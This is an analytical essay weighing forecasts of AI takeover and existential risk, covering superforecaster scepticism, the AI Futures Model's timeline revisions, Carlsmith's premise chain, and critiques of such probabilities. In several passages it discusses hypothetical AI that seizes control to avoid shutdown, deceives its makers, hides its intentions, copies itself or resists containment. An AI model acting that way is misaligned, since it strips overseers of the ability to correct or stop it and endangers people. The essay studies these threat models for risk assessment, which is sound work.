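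Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps doesn't have to give a tiny number. According to Hadshar, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to four steps towards AI systems that seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage by 2070. These multiply to about 14%. The sceptics get their result because they give the steps low probabilities, which they need to justify separately.

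Some of that support comes from the difficulty of killing everyone. One XPT team compared the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors with the two million people who live in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Another team compared these people to raccoons, which humans have never felt the need to exterminate. Forecasters on the other side replied that an AI might kill everyone without hunting anyone down, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting.

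The 2023 debate gives a rough measure of how much this argument matters. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic said 1%, about eight times the group's figure for existential catastrophe. The problem of reaching the last survivors therefore does lower the sceptics' estimates, but the worried group said 32%, so the two sides were still far apart. The argument has little force for a takeover, because an AI could control every government without reaching people in remote places such as the Sahara.

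The sceptics' doubts about motive are more relevant to takeover. They argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require removing humans. One sceptic asked who would go to the trouble of eradicating every cockroach on Earth. Others pointed out that violence and deception take effort and resources, and that a system deceiving its makers would probably do its job worse. The worried group answered that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being shut down, so an AI might seize control without any ill will. The sceptics accepted that this was possible, but wanted to see it in real systems before giving it much weight.

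They also cited earlier predictions. XPT teams mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bold claims about AI, and one of the 2023 sceptics mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Failed forecasts of AI progress are a fair reason to distrust the next one, but failed forecasts of doom are weaker evidence, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. Y2K better supports another of the sceptics' premises, that people deal with dangers they can see coming, since programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand.

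### The expectation that society will react

XPT forecasters with low estimates expected people to keep AI away from the most dangerous equipment. One team saw no reason to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would bring little benefit and a misread sensor could start a war. Another team argued that if an AI tried to take over mines, chip factories and robot plants, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers would try to stop it. A third warned that forecasters tend to underrate defence when a question has no base rate.

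At the time of the 2023 debate, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take notice. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, one of them from 60% to 30%. Three of the six gave the policy response as the reason.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by mid-2026 the median superforecaster and the median expert on the LEAP panel both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order shows that a government can act quickly against a leading developer, but it came after the models had been released. That would be too late for a system able to resist being withdrawn.

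The premise requires a warning that is frightening enough to force action but mild enough to survive, and some LEAP forecasters expect one. One of the 2023 sceptics argued that systems too weak to take over would also be too weak to deceive people well, so their makers would catch them misbehaving. This is plausible if abilities grow gradually. The argument fails if a system learns to hide its intentions before anyone has seen them, or if companies see the warning and carry on because their rivals are doing the same.

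### Objections and replies

Only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so humans would find no human extinction in their past whether the yearly risk had been one in a million or one in ten thousand. Their survival so far may therefore be weaker evidence of low risk than Laplace's rule implies. Defenders of the base-rate argument can turn to records that do not depend on the observer's species surviving, such as those of disasters that killed 1% of humanity, or the fossils of other species. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which again gives an extinction risk below 0.01% for 75 years. This is a good answer for asteroids and volcanoes, but it helps much less with AI, because no species in the fossil record was exposed to that risk.

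Worried forecasters also say that the sceptics have chosen the wrong reference class. They think the right one is the arrival of a more capable species. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Sceptics reply that most species survived. One worried participant in the 2023 debate lowered their estimate after looking more closely at how many extinctions followed the rise of humans.

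That reply supports the low figure for extinction but greatly weakens the case for a low figure for takeover. Gorillas have survived, for example, but people decide whether their forests stand. In the forum post *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff derives a starting estimate of between 5% and 60% for AI control over the resources humans now hold, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. He interprets this as the share of the future's value that will depend on what AI systems do, which need not rule out human autonomy. Still, a forecaster who uses this reference class starts far above 0.04%.

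Defenders have a better reply: gorillas did not design humans, whereas developers choose what an AI learns from, test it, and can decline to release it. One sceptic expected systems trained on human data to learn fairly human values. A worried participant countered that a system might copy human behaviour in training without acquiring the motives behind it, and then act quite differently in a new situation.

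The last objection is that nothing in the record moved as fast as AI does now. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges. Defenders answer that factories, laws and habits still change at their old speed, even when laboratory progress is fast. But LEAP forecasters, optimists and pessimists alike, agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. Very fast progress would weaken both slow adoption and timely reaction as safeguards, so a forecaster who multiplies their chances of failure as if they were independent will get too low a number.

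### What would count against this view

The sceptics' initial median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how much certain events before 2030 would raise their estimates. METR, named in the table, is a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

| Event by 2030 | Median sceptic's chance that it happens | Median sceptic's estimate if it does |
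| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the second larger than the first | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences the result of a democratic election | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Each event would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten or more, so their view does respond to evidence. They thought all three events very unlikely, and consistency required roughly this, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot also expect a greater than 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Yet even after a second, deadlier AI attack, the median sceptic would have put the risk at 1.3%, far below the worried group's 20%.

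The sceptics would also have raised their estimates if the typical XPT superforecaster came to put extinction at 5% or more, or if a panel of top superforecasters became nearly sure that a technology able to kill everyone would exist by 2100. Both conditions concern what other superforecasters will think. More direct evidence against the premise that society will react would be a serious AI disaster with a known cause, after which governments and companies made no important changes.

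## The case for high probabilities and near dates, from models of AI progress

Forecasters who expect danger soon accept Laplace's arithmetic but object that a long record is a poor guide once the causes behind it start changing quickly. Suppose a dam has stood for 40 years without overflowing. Laplace's rule gives a 1/42 chance, about 2.4%, that it will overflow in the next year. An engineer who finds the water five metres below the top and rising by a metre a week will ignore that figure and expect the dam to overflow in five weeks unless somebody opens the sluices.

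In AI, the rising quantities are computing power, software efficiency and, more recently, the amount of AI research that AI does. Forecasts that ignored them have recently been too low. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did. A model of these quantities can estimate when AI will gain a particular ability, but whether that ability would lead to a takeover needs a separate argument.

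### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed public attempt at dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027* and led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, simulates how research at a leading AI company might speed itself up. The central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its computing power and its researchers find methods that need only half as much, effective compute rises sixfold. Researchers find such methods by running experiments, and as AI improves it can do more of that work.

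The first stage of the simulation ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The original method for forecasting its arrival used time horizons, which the testing group METR measures for coding. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and extend the trend to see when AIs would reach it. They then adjust for factors that could slow or speed up the trend, such as a shortage of chips or money, or help from AI itself.

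An Automated Coder can write the code for any experiment, but somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste. The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people, a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power slows research, because a company with unlimited coders and few chips would have many experiments waiting to run.

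In the third stage the AI improves itself. Each gain in efficiency makes it a better researcher, which speeds up the next gain, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later gains take more research. If each doubling of efficiency makes the AI's research 60% more productive and the next doubling takes 40% more research, each doubling takes 1.4/1.6, or 87.5%, as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits. With the two percentages swapped, each doubling takes 14% longer than the last, and the "intelligence explosion" fizzles out. This stage includes two further milestones: Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task, and superintelligence, which is far better than they are.

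Nobody knows which of the two forces is stronger. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, another forecaster in the group, better research taste alone caused runaway acceleration in 38% of simulations, and the typical run took five years to get from Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland himself guessed about two years, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, factories and the wider economy.

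The AI Futures Project admits that data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and finds that changing one of these guesses, about whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has only eight parameters, but its date for the near-complete automation of AI research, about 2032, was within a few years of what the AI Futures Project expected at the time.

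### A version simple enough to do by hand

By August 2026 the group had lost some faith in time horizons, because it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. If S is the uplift now, M the uplift at the milestone and D the doubling time in months, then

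months until the Automated Coder = D × log₂[(M − 1) / (S − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2x now, 20x at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus one. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the milestone in May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.2x, it has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and moves the date to May 2029.

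| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Months to Automated Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |

The evidence for these inputs is thin. In surveys, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 1.25x and then, seven months later, at 4x. Taken literally, this implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer one, partly because an unusually strong model had arrived between the surveys and partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

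The date is not very sensitive to this dispute. The gain over 1x is fifteen times larger at 4x than at 1.2x, but the choice between them moves the date by only 20 months. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time would move it by as much. The greater risk to the forecast is that the uplift stops growing. It could level off at 6x or 8x if some part of programming cannot be automated for a decade, and the formula would not predict this.

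The full model can also estimate the Automated Coder's date from time horizons or from AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave nearly the same answer, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, though they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

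### Four revisions in nineteen months

The forecasts have changed considerably since publication. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, which can be earlier than the year by which the chance reaches 50%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028 at publication, and his co-authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

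A computational physicist who writes as titotal took apart the timeline model behind the scenario in June 2025. The forecasters had given about 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

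On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. An AI limited to tasks lasting a few billionths of a second would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could manage 15-minute tasks. The forecasters did not allow for any uncertainty in the 10% figure.

titotal also drew six curves that could each be defended as a fit to METR's data, which then had only eleven points. They put superhuman coding anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The second of the original model's two methods looked better grounded, because the write-up fitted a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks. In the code, however, the forecasters had entered their own dates for that step, and those differed from the dates on the fitted curve. Running the model backwards exposed another fault: it implied that AI research had been much slower in 2022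 than the forecasters themselves believed.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding errors and later published a reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They attributed the backwards result mainly to a bug, which by itself had made the date about nine months too early. After they fixed everything that titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in the simpler method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

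The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and wrote that they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually rise faster than any exponential. They also argued that the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another, so going from a thousand years to two thousand should be easier than going from one minute to two. In their original write-up, they had raised a doubt about the first argument. A tester who counts successes may find some failures on very long tasks even for an AI that beats every human, and the measured horizon would then be finite. titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that would take a person infinite time.

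The reply defends building such models at all on the grounds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a fair defence of having a model, because anyone deciding whether to start a long degree has to assume something about the next ten years, and a written model at least lets other people find its errors. It is a weaker defence of the dates, since corrections by two outside readers moved one of them by 27 months.

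The group's new model, from December 2025, put its median date for the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Most of the change came from a more careful treatment of how much AI helps research before it can do the whole job, rather than from new data. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was then late 2029. The model gave late 2030 with Lifland's settings, but he moved his own forecast to 2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

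About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New AI systems had followed the faster of two possible trends, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. At a doubling time of 4 months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

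The August 2026 update changed the method more than the dates. Previously, only some members had allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, so members' dates meant different things. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The November 2026 forecast

The largest jump followed in November. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

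Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). That is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because extra labour does not bring extra chips. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

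Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. All the post's forecasters now expected one in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown in development, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used two extrapolations alongside the old model. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The old model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

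These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them depend on the same company's recent performance. METR's evidence is also consistent with a wide range of speed-ups. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x if other companies' models are included. With the same 80% share, an overall speed-up of 1.4x would mean that AI contributes 1.3x, and 1.1x would mean that it contributes almost nothing. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are less common in real research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

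Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the companies' own statements should have persuaded people months earlier, agreed with the direction of the change but doubted its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That discount seems reasonable, because the group's central dates have moved by years in both directions in nineteen months, sometimes because of new evidence and sometimes because of a repaired formula, and the November forecast was a quick response to a single report. But a base rate drawn from centuries without AI would have stayed the same whatever METR had found.

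### Carlsmith's argument for whether

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate the probability of takeover, which a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher does not provide. It considers AI that makes and carries out plans, understands how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

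Like the worried group of 2023, Carlsmith starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. He contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. An AI that had escaped control would try to spread, and it might plan better than the people working against it.

The philosopher divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

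| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
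| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth premise describes a takeover, so these numbers imply a 5.4% chance of a takeover by 2070 and about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising only the third and fifth premises, from 40% to 57% each, would be enough to bring the chance of catastrophe to 10.4%.

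The sceptics of 2023 also multiplied the probabilities of a chain of steps, but their answer was about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's. In his argument, the trillion dollars of damage and the final loss of power can come from many systems acting separately over years. He does not rely on an intelligence explosion or on one AI outwitting the whole world. His fifth premise therefore leaves time for people to notice and respond, which is one reason he gives it only 40%.

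### Do long chains mislead?

One objection to this method is that it produces low numbers almost automatically. People are reluctant to call any uncertain step 95% likely, so they write 80%. Six steps at 80% multiply to 26%, while six at 95% multiply to 74%. Few people can tell 80% from 95% for a single claim about the 2050s, but over six steps the difference nearly triples the result.

It is also hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. To judge the fifth, a forecaster has to imagine that companies have released power-seeking systems that have already done a trillion dollars' worth of harm, so testing and regulation have evidently failed at least once. A forecaster who keeps today's level of trust in regulators will give too low a number. The chain also describes only one route, so the total would be higher if it included takeovers after 2070 or ones in which power-seeking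 came from something other than a fault in the AI's objectives.

If the chain leaves out a necessary step, the bias runs the other way and the estimate is too high. Suppose a takeover also requires that no major government shuts the systems down after the first disaster, and a forecaster forgot this when judging premise five. If that step has a 50% chance, the true probability is half the stated one. The argument has no natural number of steps, so counting them won't reveal an omission. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises but divides the argument differently, with separate claims for an AI having the wrong goals and for its seeking power because of them. Carlsmith knew of these problems and wrote an appendix about the risks of multi-step arguments. Forecasters can check their answer by also estimating the final outcome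 directly and looking for the reason if the two estimates disagree.

### Uncertain inputs

Alex Bates, an analyst with a background in health economics, pointed out that Carlsmith's chain uses one number for each premise, although informed people disagree widely about those numbers. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their own estimates, using a version of the chain that assumed very capable AI would eventually be invented and left out deliberate misuse. The ordinary calculation gave a risk of 18.7%.

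He then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which drew one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates's preferred average, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

When probabilities are multiplied in a chain, a high one can't offset a low one. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a step that is certain leaves the result at 1.3%. One very low estimate anywhere in the chain therefore makes the whole product low, and with six or so questions, most random combinations of answers contain at least one low estimate.

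Bates concluded that the world is more likely than not to be one where the risk is low, but this doesn't mean the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. If a chain has two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their geometric mean is 9%, but their ordinary mean is 25%, exactly what a forecaster gets by calling each step 50% and multiplying. Someone betting on the outcome should use 25%. Bates's simulations behaved the same way, with an ordinary mean close to the usual estimates of the time.

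Drawing each answer from a different person also assumes that the uncertainties are unrelated. They probably are related, since a person who thinks AI is hard to align may well also think it is hard to stop. If the two probabilities in the two-step example are always both low or both high, the products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%. Multiplying the average answers then gives a figure that is too low.

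The analysis is more useful for showing which question to study. For an AI acting against its makers' wishes, the question that best separated low-risk simulations from high-risk ones was whether people could contain the system before it disempowered them. Self-described experts and other respondents also disagreed most on this question. The experts put the chance that people would fail at three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two.

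### From ability to takeover

None of the timeline models has a variable for what an AI wants or whether people could stop it. The November post warns that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, but the forecasters could hold that judgement whatever date their model gave. Mowshowitz separates several meanings of "timelines": when an ability arrives, when it affects the physical world, when human decisions stop mattering, and when a visible takeover happens. He thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is nearly as likely as not, and that humanity passing the point of no return that year is realistic but unlikely. He also reports Christiano's prediction that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, which includes judgements about motives and defences that the timeline models leave out.

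Carlsmith's table shows roughly how much depends on those judgements. If the timeline models persuade a forecaster that very capable AI is certain to arrive and that companies are certain to use it, the first two premises rise to 100% and the total goes from 5% to 10%. Very fast progress could also raise the later premises, but a forecaster has to estimate that effect without a trend to extrapolate. If two people accept the same date, but one gives premises three, four and five 20% each and the other gives them 80% each, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 0.8% and 49% respectively.

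## The case that no probability can be justified

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think a government should use neither the 0.8% nor the 49%. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can justify any particular figure for the risk well enough to base public policy on it. They don't object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them for their own plans, and they don't claim the risk is zero.

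Such figures still feature in public debate. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger gave this estimate in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a minister who hears that figure should first ask what it is based on.

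### Three ways to support a number

The argument starts from the political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes nobody a reason, since anyone can decline the bet. But a government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download leaves people who stood to benefit worse off, so it owes them an explanation. If the ban rests on a forecast, the forecaster has to provide that explanation.

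Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, deduce the number from a reliable theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers estimate a customer's risk by counting past claims among similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer chooses, which is good enough to set a premium. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a uniquely correct set of cases to compare it with, so AI differs from car insurance in degree. But the difference is very large, since Laplace's rule gave answers from 0.04% to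 51% depending on what the forecaster chose to count.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Combining the frequency with this threshold gives a probability. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the unknowns in AI concern technical progress and government. Some researchers have estimated the computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, and then guessing how much computing a brain does. Even if they were right on both counts, their estimate would not show whether people could control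 AGI. The AI Futures Project's timeline models don't address control either. Carlsmith does estimate the probability of takeover from a chain of premises, but the probabilities he multiplies are personal judgements, and the result can be no better grounded than they are.

The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective estimate still needs a record or a theory behind it, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from showing one. They looked at the reasons that XPT participants gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The estimates varied accordingly, with a quarter of the AI experts giving 12% or more and a quarter of the superforecasters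 giving close to zero. Averaging the estimates helps only if their errors differ, and people with no evidence may all share the same bias.

A better model would not remove the guesswork either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that anyone estimating a small risk must allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong, and that this chance often matters more than the original figure. But no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong, so the forecaster has to guess.

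The premises about records and theories are hard to dispute, but they apply to more than AI takeover. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know or can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Nuclear war would count as uncertainty, yet governments have planned around their beliefs about its likelihood for decades. In an answer in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg and a fellow forecasting researcher grant that nuclear war is close to a definitional example of Knight's uncertainty, but argue that breaking the problem into pieces moves it closer to risk. A forecaster could, for instance, count how often conventional clashes between nuclear powers have escalated.

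Takeover can be broken into parts in the same way, and some of them have data, such as the growth of time horizons. Containment may matter most, judging by Bates's simulations, but it has the least data because no one has yet had to contain a system able to take over.

### Why the estimates may run high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, mainly because of who supplies them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is immensely powerful can rationally fear that its effects will be terrible. Within the smaller community that works on AI safety, a high "p(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the chance of disaster, has also become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long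 worried about existential risk.

Election forecasters who share a bias would discover it after a few elections, but AI forecasters get no such correction, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep roughly the beliefs they started with. The XPT's organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters rewarded for predicting one another's answers may also start from those medians, and their estimates could converge without any new evidence.

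Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score's infinite penalty for calling something impossible gives an unsure forecaster a reason to answer near the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the forecaster expects the best score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". Even if it is, 3.4% is the right figure for a single bet, for the same reason that the ordinary mean was the right summary of Bates's simulations, so the log score does not reward exaggeration here.

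Estimates could also be too low, because people whose salaries depend on AI have a motive to think it safe, and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. The selection explanation fits the AI Impacts survey poorly, since respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole group.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to give estimates that are too low. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, because the people who want to restrict others' freedom rely on high estimates and so must defend them. This is a reasonable way to assign the burden of proof, but it doesn't bear on how large the risk is. A reader who remembers only the list of upward biases will end up with a lower estimate than the evidence supports.

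### A test of forecasting skill

A forecaster who can't explain a probability estimate might still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record would not reveal a tendency to overestimate the chance of rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but they estimate that F and G would have to answer about a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better average log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

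They worked in orders of magnitude and dropped the constants. The working that follows is not theirs, and it puts the constants back.

Let p be the true probability and ε the lowest number that G will give, here 0.01. On a question where p is below ε, F's expected Brier score is better than G's by (ε − p)². On all other questions the advantage is zero. The average over the whole range is therefore

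∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per question.

With the log score, F's expected advantage when p is below ε is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)],

and the average over the whole range is about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per question.

Luck easily hides advantages this small. From one question to the next, F's score has a variance of 0.25 under the log rule and about 0.039 under the Brier rule (the essay uses roughly 0.1 for both). If F and G answer different questions, both forecasters' luck affects the comparison, and the number of questions that each must answer is

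N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / advantage².

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. The calculation gives about 2.1 billion questions for the log score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score, so the essay's Brier figure is about right but its log figure is about twenty times too low.

Most of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If both answer the same questions, they agree on 99% of them, and luck on those doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The relevant variance is then the variance of that difference, which is only about ε²/4 for the log score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score, and the factor of 2 disappears from the formula.

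| | Log score | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants restored | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly too low. Of 110,000 questions, about 1,100 would have a true probability below 1%, and only five or six of those events would happen, which is too few for a bell curve to fit well.

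The correction doesn't change the practical conclusion. Forecasting tournaments ask dozens or hundreds of questions, few of them about events rarer than one in a hundred, so no tournament comes close to even 80,000 questions. A tournament that asked only about rare events would need far fewer, but its organisers would have to find about a thousand such events and know in advance that they were rare.

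However, G's error is also mild. If the true probabilities are spread evenly below 1%, they average 0.5%, so G's answers on those questions are on average about double the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about much larger errors, such as saying 1% when the truth is one in a million, and those are much easier to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, the forecasts would look doubtful, because correct forecasts would have only about a 5% chance of that result. The essay's claim that nobody could detect systematic exaggeration of rare risks is therefore too strong.

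Even this check would be of limited use for AI. A forecaster's answers to 300 questions about dam failures, coups and epidemics could show that they overestimate the probability of rare events in general. But applying that result to an AI takeover requires assuming that forecasting a takeover is similar enough to forecasting a dam failure, which brings back the reference class problem.

### Numbers and words

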